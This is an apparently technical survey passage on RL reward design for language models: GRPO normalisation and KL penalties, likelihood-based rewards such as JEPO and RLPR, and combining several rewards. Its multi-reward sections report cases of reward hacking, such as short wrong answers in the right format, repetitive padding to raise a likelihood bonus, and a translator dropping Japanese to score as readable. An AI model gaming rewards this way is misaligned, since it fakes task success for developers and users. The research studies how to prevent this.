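GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a different effect when rewards can take more than two values. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with groups of two answers, GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward gap. The mean of two rewards is halfway between them, and their standard deviation is half the distance between them, so the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1.

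| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages | Without the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1 and +1 | −0.05 and +0.05 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −1 and +1 | −0.40 and +0.40 |

The second gap is eight times as large, but GRPO reinforces the better answer equally in both cases. It would do the same for rewards of 0.100 and 0.101, where the difference may be only noise in the reward model.

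In large groups, the advantage approaches the difference between the reward and the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. If only two different rewards occur, the size of the gap between them still doesn't affect the advantages. If half the answers score 0.1 and the other half score 0.2, the advantages are −1 and +1, and replacing 0.2 with 0.9 doesn't change them. If only a quarter get the higher score, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, whether that score is 0.2 or 0.9.

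The gaps matter once a question has three or more different rewards. Suppose a third of the answers score 0.1, a third 0.2 and a third 0.9. The advantages are then −0.84, −0.56 and +1.40, so the gap between 0.1 and 0.9 is still eight times the gap between 0.1 and 0.2. Large groups preserve the relative sizes of gaps within a question but not between questions. In the egg example, the advantages in a large group would reflect that the missing tip matters much less than the wrong time, but not whether boiling an egg well matters more than answering some other question well.

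### Where GRPO's penalty leads

GRPO's original form also includes a KL penalty, but Vojnovic and Yun find that it doesn't lead to the usual exponential policy. The penalty is the average, over sampled answers, of

π₀(y)/π(y) − log(π₀(y)/π(y)) − 1

When the samples come from the current policy, this average equals the ordinary KL divergence. But the update treats the samples as fixed, so it ignores how changing the policy changes which answers appear. The penalty therefore has the slope of the forward KL divergence. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this.

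They then look for policies that further training would leave unchanged, ignoring the cap that GRPO puts on the size of each update. If a(y) is the average advantage of answer y in groups sampled from the final policy, every answer that the policy still gives satisfies

π(y) = π₀(y) × β/(β − a(y))

This has the same form as Zhang and Ba's optimal policy under a forward penalty, with the advantage in place of the reward. Since probabilities are positive, a(y) must be less than β. With two possible answers and groups of two, the better answer has an advantage of +1 when the other sample is the worse answer and 0 when both samples are the better answer. Its average advantage is therefore the probability of the worse answer, which must end up below β.

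The table shows the final probability of the better answer if the starting model gives it 10% of the time. It uses a β of 0.04, the default in Hugging Face's training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper.

| Method | Rewards 0.1 and 0.2 | Rewards 0.1 and 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual exponential policy | 58% | Over 99.99% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 99.9% | 99.9% |

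Under GRPO, any improvement in reward, however small, justifies an almost complete switch to the better answer, whereas the usual formula justifies only a moderate change for a small improvement. The starting probability also hardly matters under GRPO. With groups of two, even an answer that the starting model gives one time in a million would end up with a probability of at least 96%, if it were sampled often enough during training for the model to learn from it.

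Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the penalty on questions whose answers get similar scores. In large groups, it has the same effect as using the raw rewards with a penalty weight of β times the standard deviation. A question whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 therefore gets one eighth of the penalty weight of a question with a standard deviation of 0.4.

Vojnovic and Yun show that two changes together restore the usual exponential policy: reweighting the penalty so that it has the slope of the ordinary KL divergence, and no longer dividing by the standard deviation. Correcting the penalty alone gives a policy that is exponential in the advantage, so the size of the reward gap would still have no effect in groups of two. Dropping the penalty, as several recent recipes do, removes the unusual formula but not the division by the standard deviation.

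### Dropping the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, leaves out the division and an adjustment for answer length. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares it with standard GRPO on grade-school maths, using a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 training steps, two runs of Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for the standard method. Dividing by the mean, as MaxRL does, also made little difference. The test was too short to rule out the kind of late divergence that Tajwar and colleagues saw after 30 passes through their data.

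Bay and Yearick found a clearer difference in a longer simulation with 6,000 artificial questions. GRPO raised the pass rates of the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. This is consistent with the weights above. However, each simulated question had its own adjustable number, so progress on one question could not harm another. Thrampoulidis and colleagues say the practical debate is unresolved and cite a large study in which RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, was competitive with GRPO.

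They also note that statisticians have long used the arcsine of the square root to stabilise variance. If a pass rate is estimated from M samples, the variance of the transformed estimate is about 1/(4M) at almost any pass rate. Nobody has yet shown that this property makes training work better.

For rewards with more than two values, dividing by the standard deviation can change the final policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that include a bonus for giving varied answers. The division moved the predicted final policy by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and models trained from Qwen3.5-9B came within 0.01 of the prediction.

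Simply removing the division can also cause problems, at least when training adds several rewards together. In an experiment on calling software tools, *GDPO* (2026) reports that average accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it, but the share of answers in the required format fell from 76% to zero when it was removed.

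## Should a reward built from a prediction loss use probabilities or their logarithms?

Many questions have no reliable automatic checker but have a known good answer, such as a textbook proof. A developer can let the model write its reasoning, append this reference answer, and reward the reasoning according to how well the model then predicts the answer. The model doesn't have to write an answer of its own.

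The usual prediction loss is the negative log-probability, so the most direct reward is log p, where p is the probability of the whole reference answer given the question and the reasoning. Developers also use p itself, or the average probability or log-probability of the answer's tokens.

Suppose the reference answer has 100 tokens. The table shows four rewards when the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, when one token's probability drops to 0.01, and when every token's probability drops to 0.89.

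| Reward | All tokens at 0.9 | One token at 0.01 | All tokens at 0.89 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.00003 | 0.0000003 | 0.000009 |
| Log-probability | −10.5 | −15.0 | −11.7 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.105 | −0.150 | −0.117 |
| Average token probability | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.890 |

The single bad token divides the probability by 90, but the probability-based reward changes by only 0.00003 because it was already almost zero. The log-probability falls by 4.5, while the average token probability barely changes.

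For a single question, the first three rewards always rank lines of reasoning in the same order, but the average token probability can rank them differently. Here it is slightly higher for the line with one very bad token than for the line with a small loss on every token, while the other three rewards are much higher for the second line. Which ranking is better depends on the bad token. If the model merely expected a synonym, the drop to 0.01 hardly matters, but if the token is "not" or the final number, that token may be the only one that matters.

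### Probability as a success rate

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to use the probability p. If only one string counts as correct, p is the chance that the model will answer correctly after a given line of reasoning. Averaged over the lines of reasoning the model samples, p equals the pass rate. The paper's method, VeriFree, therefore has the same objective as REINFORCE with a right-or-wrong reward, but with less noise. For example, if a line of reasoning leaves a 30% chance of a correct answer, REINFORCE samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, while VeriFree always gives 0.3.

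Qwen3 models were trained on about 61,000 questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when trained with a separate verifier model. At two smaller sizes, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

The equivalence with a success rate no longer holds when several strings are correct, such as 8/5 and 1.6. Adding equivalent answers to the training data improved VeriFree slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) instead lets the model write an answer, then measures how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after that answer. This gives partial credit to answers that agree with the reference in substance.

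Zhou and colleagues also object to the logarithm. The model in training computes its own reward, so the update has two parts. One part makes well-rewarded reasoning more likely, and the other makes the reference answer more likely after whatever reasoning the model wrote. With a reward of log p, the second part is ∇log p, the ordinary fine-tuning update at full strength. With a reward of p, it is p × ∇log p, which is tiny when the reasoning points to a different answer. In their example, the model's reasoning leads to 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The log reward still pushes the model to answer 6 after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning.

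Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, found some support for this worry. They gave the second part an adjustable weight. Weights between 0 and 0.01 tended to work best for short maths answers, but they needed a weight of about 1 for long answers.

### The log of an average

Averaging log p over lines of reasoning makes a policy averse to risk. Suppose one policy writes two lines of reasoning equally often, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.001 after the second. Under another policy, the answer always has a probability of 0.1. The first policy has the higher average probability, about 0.45 against 0.1, but a reward of log p favors the second, because its average natural log is about −2.3 against −3.5 for the first.

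| | Mixed policy | Steady policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of giving the reference answer | 45% | 10% |
| Average of the logs | −3.51 | −2.30 |
| Log of the average | −0.80 | −2.30 |

Training on the plain log-probability reward maximises the average of the logs, which is higher for the steady policy even though that policy succeeds less than a quarter as often as the mixed one. The log of the average, which measures how well the model predicts the answer overall, is higher for the mixed policy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs cannot exceed the log of the average.

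JEPO, Tang and colleagues' method, samples n lines of reasoning, averages their probabilities, and then takes the logarithm. With one sample, this is the plain log-probability. As n grows, the result approaches the log of the overall probability, which for a single correct string is the log of the pass rate. Each sample's credit is the group's value minus the value the group would have without that sample. For a group made up of the two lines of reasoning above, the credits before any rescaling are +6.11 and −0.69. Comparing each one's plain log-probability with the other's would give +6.80 and −6.80. JEPO therefore gives a failed attempt only a small penalty when another attempt in the group has succeeded.

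On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, JEPO with four samples did as well on test problems as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The single-sample version did worse.

Tang and colleagues warn against dividing log-probabilities by the answer's length, which made JEPO work poorly on proofs. When the reward is a plain log-probability, the division only changes how much each question counts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel that change. JEPO averages probabilities across samples, so the division also changes how the samples compare. If a 500-token proof has a log-probability of −600 after one sample of reasoning and −610 after another, the first probability is about 22,000 times the second and dominates the average. After division by 500, JEPO averages 0.301 and 0.295, so the better reasoning hardly stands out.

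### A direct comparison

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on four datasets, using two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. MATH and DeepScaleR have short maths answers that a program can check. The other two datasets have long answers, which are proofs in NuminaProof and mostly replies to general instructions in Alpaca. The baselines were reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the reference answer from the question, without reasoning.

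The table gives the results for Llama on MATH. Those for the reinforcement learning methods are averages over two runs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to giving each token of the reference answer a probability of 1/2.

| Training | Most likely answer correct | Sampled answer correct | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 |
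| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.25 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 |

All the rewards do about equally well when the model always picks its most likely next token. When answers are sampled instead, log-probability trailed probability by 7 to 11 points across the four combinations of model and maths dataset. As with pass rates, the logarithm gives much more weight to gains at small probabilities, so it strongly discourages confident mistakes. The model therefore spreads its probability over more answers, which lowers perplexity but makes sampled answers wrong more often.

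The probability reward failed on long answers. The table shows Llama's perplexity on reference answers, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. The five tokens listed for ordinary fine-tuning are only formatting.

| Training | Proofs | General instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.85 (134) |
| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 4.84 (59) |
| Average token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.59 (9) |
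| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.56 (14) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.57 (15) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.04 (5) | 2.56 (5) |

At a perplexity of 3.62, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, too small for a standard 32-bit number to represent. A reward based on that probability is effectively zero whatever the model writes. A log-probability reward still distinguishes better reasoning from worse, but training with it only matched ordinary fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one author's wording, so these results don't show whether the models write better proofs.

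Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. This conclusion depends on judging maths by the most likely answer, and it slightly understates how well the average token probability performs. On sampled answers, that reward beat log-probability by 3 to 4 points in all four maths combinations. Its perplexity was at most 0.03 higher on long answers, but clearly worse on maths.

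They also found JEPO's extra complexity unjustified, because it did about as well as plain log-probability on the model's most likely answers. But on sampled answers, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher when both methods used groups of four. One would expect this advantage from an objective closer to the success rate.

### The case for averaging token probabilities

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced the average token probability in *RLPR*. They wanted to train on answers of any length and found the probability of the whole sequence too sensitive to small changes, such as synonyms. In their example, one line of reasoning gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is five times as large in the second case, but the average only rises from 0.537 to 0.550. The logarithm is just as sensitive as the product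 because it also depends on ratios.

When Yu and colleagues replaced the average with the sequence likelihood, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. The model had scored 41.4% before any training, so training with this reward made it worse. It is unclear which reward they tested, because their formula for sequence likelihood takes the nth root of the product, but their explanation describes the tenfold swings of the plain product. Neither is the log-probability, so the result doesn't show that averaging works better than using the logarithm.

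Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and set any negative result to zero. The subtraction alone would have no effect when training compares lines of reasoning on the same question, because it lowers all their scores by the same amount. The 2.7-point gain on TheoremQA presumably comes from setting negative results to zero, which treats all reasoning that makes the prediction worse as equally bad.

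### Why the written reasoning shrinks

With log-probability rewards, the reasoning became shorter early in training on all four datasets. It grew longer again on maths but nearly disappeared on long answers, which turned the method into ordinary fine-tuning. The second table shows that using the average token probability had the same effect on long answers, so the logarithm can't be the whole cause.

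Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely trigger by sampling 1,000 chains of reasoning for each of 100 problems from the untrained models. For a given problem, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. Training compares samples for the same problem, so it initially favours shorter reasoning. Raw probabilities showed no such correlation, because nearly all were close to zero.

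Penalising short reasoning or strengthening the KL penalty kept the reasoning longer but made the predictions worse. When a model was first taught to predict reference answers after its own reasoning, its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity still only matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

They suggest that a long answer lets the model reason internally as it goes. The reference proof may also already contain the reasoning the model needs. The model can read the first 49 tokens when it predicts the 50th, so a separate plan may add little. Longer training might still help. When Tang and colleagues trained for roughly ten times as long, with larger batches, JEPO eventually predicted unseen proofs better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

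Reasoning can also collapse under ordinary rewards. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning shrank towards nothing after about 70 steps of training on subjective labels, because guessing the label directly received at least as much reward as reasoning first. The common factor seems to be that reasoning doesn't increase the reward early in training.

One method, NOVER, uses a formula that counteracts the shortening of reasoning. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it divides the average loss per token by 1 + log(reasoning length), then exponentiates the result to get a perplexity, where lower is better. With an average loss of 1.2, the perplexity is 1.44 for ten tokens of reasoning and 1.24 for a hundred. NOVER then rewards only the ranking within the group, so the adjustment for length affects training but the exponential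 does not.

*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that as reasoning grew longer, the rewards for reasoning that ended in right and wrong answers moved closer together, and rewards within a group varied less. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which magnifies differences that have little to do with quality. The paper proposes selecting questions less likely to cause this and penalising needless length. This method improved on RLPR by up to 4 points on six of seven benchmarks.

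Taking logarithms may not help here. Kao and colleagues also give conditions under which the log of the ratio between two such probabilities tends to zero, which would make log-probability rewards nearly equal too. But for reasoning of equal length, those conditions assume nearly all of the conclusion, so the experiments are stronger evidence than this result.

All these methods depend on a fixed reference answer. When *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for the likelihood of the model's own response, the model learned to write long, repetitive text. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

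### Is consistency with pretraining a reason?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues favour log-probability partly because it matches the loss that language models minimise in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. That is a good reason if the aim is still prediction. Suppose people answer a question with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. The model maximises its average log reward by giving the two words those same probabilities. With a probability reward, it does best by always saying "tea", which gives an average reward of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the 60/40 split.

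The strongest version of this argument is in *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to write a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. The reward is the log-probability of the actual token after the thought, minus its log-probability under a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't think first. Averaged over the text, this reward equals the reduction in prediction loss, so here the logarithm follows from the goal of reducing that loss.

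In their tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.0% on maths and science benchmarks, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. It also beat an earlier method that rewards correct guesses of the upcoming text, by nearly 4% in relative terms. Because a reward for correct guesses is on average a probability reward, this is the closest test of logarithms against probabilities in pretraining. However, the earlier method often trains only on harder tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logarithm.

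Predicting the reference answer and answering well are different aims when a question has many acceptable answers. On a maths dataset that accepts equivalent expressions, Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a checker made the model more accurate without improving its prediction of the reference answers. Matching pretraining is therefore only a convenience for a developer who just wants correct answers, and they need another reason to use the logarithm, such as avoiding vanishing rewards on long answers.

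A later test found little difference between log-probability and right-or-wrong rewards on questions with short answers. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with each reward on a mix of maths and general questions. Average accuracy on maths and science was 31.49% with the log-probability reward and 31.48% with the right-or-wrong reward. On general benchmarks it was 36.37% and 34.56%. These scores come from always picking the most likely next token, which, as the results on MATH showed, hides the logarithm's main drawback.

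Developers can also combine a checker's reward with JEPO. On a dataset where at least 40% of the answers couldn't be checked by a program, Tang and colleagues used the checker's reward whenever at least one sampled answer passed, and JEPO otherwise. When scored by the checker alone, the combination improved about as fast as checker-only training. It did slightly better than checker-only training when a language model also judged the answers the checker had rejected.

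## How should rewards for several goals be combined?

Developers often want answers that are helpful, harmless, correct and short, and they may have a separate reward for each goal. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, such as

0.6 × helpfulness + 0.4 × harmlessness

With these weights, gaining one point of helpfulness makes up for losing 1.5 points of harmlessness. That trade-off is hard to interpret unless the developer knows how large a point is on each scale. Whatever the weights, a high enough score on one goal can make up for a terrible score on the other.

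*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how the scale problem affects GRPO. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

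They then trained small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. One of its outputs, written in English, scored 0.99 for readability. A language model judge rated this model's output above the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

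The exchange problem can arise even when every reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for a right answer, the required format and an acceptable length. A short wrong answer in the right format earns two of the three points. Within five training steps, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

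### Adding log-sigmoids

With one goal, the log-sigmoid reward is the log-probability that an answer is good, meaning that a judge would prefer it to a reference answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues extend this to several goals by using the log-probability that an answer is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, that probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − ref₁) + log σ(r₂(y) − ref₂) + …

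Their example compares a balanced answer with a lopsided one.

| | Balanced answer | Lopsided answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being good on each goal | 90% and 90% | 45% and 99% |
| Product of the odds | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.82 × 99 = 81 |
| Product of the probabilities | 0.81 | 0.45 |

With β at 1, training on the sum of raw rewards multiplies each answer's starting probability by the product of its odds. This product is the same for both answers, so their relative probabilities don't change. Training on the transformed sum instead multiplies each starting probability by the product of the probabilities corresponding to those odds, which favours the balanced answer by about 1.8 to 1.

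This protection works only when the high score is above its reference. Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line, so a point gained on one bad score still roughly offsets a point lost on another. An answer 4 points below both references has only about a 10% advantage over one that is 2 points below the first and 6 below the second.

### When the judgements aren't independent

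The independence assumption is that, for a given answer, knowing whether a judge finds it helpful doesn't help predict whether the judge finds it harmless. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be correlated across answers. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues need this assumption because each reward model gives only the probability for its own goal, and those separate probabilities don't determine the joint probability.

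Suppose an answer about medicine contains a wrong dose that half of the judges notice. Those who notice call the answer both unhelpful and harmful, and the rest call it good on both counts. Each reward model correctly gives the answer a 50% chance of being judged good on its goal. The transformed sum treats the chance of being judged good on both as 25%, but the actual chance is 50%. Suppose a second answer has a 60% chance on each goal, and the two judgements are independent. Its chance of being judged good on both is 36%. The sum ranks the second answer higher, although the first is more likely to be judged good on both.

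The error can also go the other way. If the judges who value an answer's detail are the same ones who find that detail dangerous, the answer can score 50% on each goal without satisfying any judge on both.

The assumption matters less when the probabilities are high. An answer that is good on each of two goals 90% of the time is good on both between 80% and 90% of the time, however the two goals are related. For the lopsided answer, the range is 44% to 45%, so the balanced answer wins by at least 1.78 to 1. A more common problem may be overlapping goals, such as correctness and factuality. If two rewards measure the same thing, adding both counts it twice, and a plain weighted sum has the same problem.

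### The helpful-and-harmless test

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method with two reward models, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both goals. Adding the transformed rewards produced winning answers more often than a weighted sum of raw rewards with the best of nine weights, both in RLHF and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers.

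Much of the gain seems to come from how the method combines goals. Best-of-N selection is the cleaner test of this because it involves no training. With a single reward, an order-preserving transform can't change which answer comes first, but transforming each of two rewards before adding them can. The transformed sum also did better in RLHF when the policy had moved only slightly from the starting model, which left little room for reward hacking. It produced answers whose two scores were closer together.

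However, the test counts only answers that score above a threshold on both goals, and the transformed sum maximises nearly the same thing. In the best-of-N runs, the references were estimates of the same medians. A developer who cared about total reward would have no reason to prefer these results.

The method uses the reference values, rather than weights, to balance the goals. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes that reward flatten sooner, which shifts training towards harmlessness. Weighting the transformed rewards would also have a fairly natural interpretation, although Wang, Nagpal and colleagues say it would have no clear one. Doubling the weight on harmlessness squares the probability that the answer is harmless, as if two independent judges both had to call it harmless.

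### A curve from economics

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar curve from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe the value of a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less value than the last. This added value falls towards zero as bread becomes plentiful and grows without limit as it runs out.

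Their transform has a threshold t, a penalty b and a curvature c:

- above the threshold, ((r − t + 1)^(1 − c) − 1) / (1 − c)
- at or below it, b × (r − t)

When c is 1, the first formula becomes log(r − t + 1). A search over a small set of values gave a threshold of 0, a penalty of 2 and a curvature of 1.

| Reward | Inada-inspired transform | Log-sigmoid, reference at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | −8 | −4.02 |
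| −2 | −4 | −2.13 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 1.10 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 1.61 | −0.02 |

Both curves are steeper for low rewards, but the Inada-inspired one has no upper limit. It also follows the Inada conditions from economics only loosely. They require the slope to grow without limit, but the curve is a straight line below the threshold, so its slope never exceeds b.

The main experiment trained Google's Gemma 2B and transformed only the harmlessness reward before adding the helpfulness reward. The baseline added the two rewards without transforming either. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred each version to the baseline, leaving out ties.

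| Version | More harmless | More helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty and curve | 75% | 52% |
| Curve only | 88% | 7% |
| Penalty only | 65% | 60% |

The version with only the penalty, which just doubles negative harmlessness rewards, beat the baseline on both goals. If ties count as half a win, its win rate averages 58% across the two goals, slightly more than the full transform's 56.5%, so there is little evidence here for the logarithm. The version with only the curve became evasive, although a flatter reward for harmlessness should have given helpfulness more influence.

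Transforming the helpfulness reward instead also gave erratic results. With the curve in place and the threshold at 0, raising the penalty for unhelpful answers from 1 to 3 cut the helpfulness win rate from 61% to 29%, although the penalty is meant to make answers more helpful. This makes it hard to trust explanations that attribute the 75% figure to the curve's shape. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge some sensitivity to these settings. They also didn't compare the transform with a tuned weighted sum.

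Using a threshold of 0 on every prompt is another weakness, because comparisons don't determine where each prompt's zero lies. And since the helpfulness reward stays linear, enough helpfulness can still offset any amount of harm, and the penalty only doubles the amount needed.

### Normalising each reward separately

A developer can deal with scale by normalising each reward within its group before adding. The advantage becomes

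w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁)/spread₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂)/spread₂

where each spread is a standard deviation. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this in 2025. *GDPO*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses the same formula and then normalises the results across the whole batch, which stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Multiplying any reward by a positive constant now has no effect.

Suppose two rewards can each be 0 or 1, and the model samples two answers, the first of which meets neither goal. The total rewards are 0 and 1 if the second answer meets one goal, and 0 and 2 if it meets both. Normalising the total gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second, so meeting both goals gets twice the reinforcement of meeting one.

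*BalCapRL* (2026) makes this argument more generally. If developers add the rewards before normalising, answers with the same total always get the same advantage, while normalising each reward separately can give them different advantages. But for any one group, the formula above is still a weighted sum, with weights of w₁/spread₁ and w₂/spread₂. It gives equal advantages to different sets of answers than a plain sum does, and a high score on one goal can still offset a low one on another.

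Normalising each goal's rewards separately also doesn't always separate tied answers. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one goal and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel, so all three advantages are zero. *GDPO* gives this same example but says the advantages would be non-zero.

When normalising each reward separately breaks a tie, it may favour the wrong answer. For example, a group of four answers might include two that are wrong but well formatted.

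| Answer | Correct | Right format | Normalising the total | Normalising separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, good format | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Right, bad format | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| Wrong, good format (two answers) | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

Three of the four answers have the right format, so the formatting reward has the smaller spread and gets the larger weight. The correct answer with bad formatting ends up with the lowest advantage. If most answers in a group were well formatted and fewer were correct than badly formatted, correctness would get the larger weight. The relative weight of the goals therefore changes from question to question, for reasons unrelated to what the developer values.

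Even so, the method often works better than normalising the total. Across five combinations of model and language pair in the translation experiments, the judge preferred its output to the untrained model's 68% to 89% of the time, compared with 33% to 66% for ordinary GRPO. On maths with a length limit, *GDPO* reports higher accuracy than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and fewer overlong answers in all 15. With three rewards for code, pass rates were about equal, but the code had fewer bugs than GRPO's.

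Yuan, Fan and colleagues provide an independent test with their three maths rewards. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks. The adaptive weights rise for any reward that is low, unstable or not improving.

| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55.9% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 37.5% |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | 52.5% |
| PPO, plain sum | 54.3% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7% |

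Normalising the rewards separately recovered most of the lost accuracy but still left the model worse than before training. PPO did slightly better with a plain sum, so the damage came from combining the sum with GRPO. The adaptive weights gave the best accuracy but cut format compliance from 94% to 70%. The plain sum scored higher on the equal average of accuracy, format and length, which is what its weights specified, at 75.4 against 66.8.

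### Sum, product and minimum

Suppose three answers have scores between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and safety.

| Scores | Sum | Product | Sum of logarithms | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 and 0.3 | **1.30** | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.45 | 1.25 | **0.36** | **−1.02** | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −1.39 | **0.50** |

The sum, the product and the minimum each rank a different answer highest. The sum of logarithms ranks answers with positive scores in the same order as the product, because log x + log y = log(xy) and the logarithm is an increasing function. Best-of-N sampling would therefore select the same answer with either.

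Training with a KL penalty would treat the product and the sum of logarithms differently. With β at 1, using the product as the reward multiplies the odds of producing a perfect answer rather than one with a product of 0 by only 2.7. Using the sum of logarithms gives the answer with a product of 0 a reward of minus infinity, so the optimal policy never produces it.

Sums, products and minimums require different information about the scores. Adding a constant to one score doesn't change the ranking by sum, but changing that score's units can. Changing units doesn't affect the ranking by product, but adding a constant can, so the scores need a meaningful zero. They also can't be negative, or two bad scores would multiply into a good one. Using the minimum requires 0.5 for safety to mean the same level of quality as 0.5 for helpfulness, and only improvements in the worst score count.

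Multiplying rewards can make the result too sensitive to values near zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) trains a model to choose lists of recommended items. It rescales each reward to run from 0 to 1 within a group, raises anything below 0.0001 to that value, and takes a weighted geometric mean. With two equally weighted goals, a list that is best on one and worst on the other gets 0.01, even if it is worst by only a small margin. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) reduces this sensitivity by multiplying by factors that can't reach zero.

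Experiments don't clearly favour multiplying rewards over adding them. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trained a model that works with images and text, using rewards for deciding whether to reason, reasoning well and answering correctly. Multiplying the three beat averaging them by 2.3 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from poorly chosen weights in the average, because *Self-Harmony* (2025) found that a sum ended up about equal to a product when its weights matched each part's influence in the product, although training with the product was slightly faster at first. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum to score the steps of a mathematical argument because one error invalidates a proof, although the mean performed slightly better.

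### Where trade-offs belong

A weighted sum suits goals that are each valuable alone and that the designer is willing to trade off against each other. For example, an answer about cooking an egg could reasonably be a little longer to include a useful tip, but no amount of brevity should make up for a wrong cooking time.

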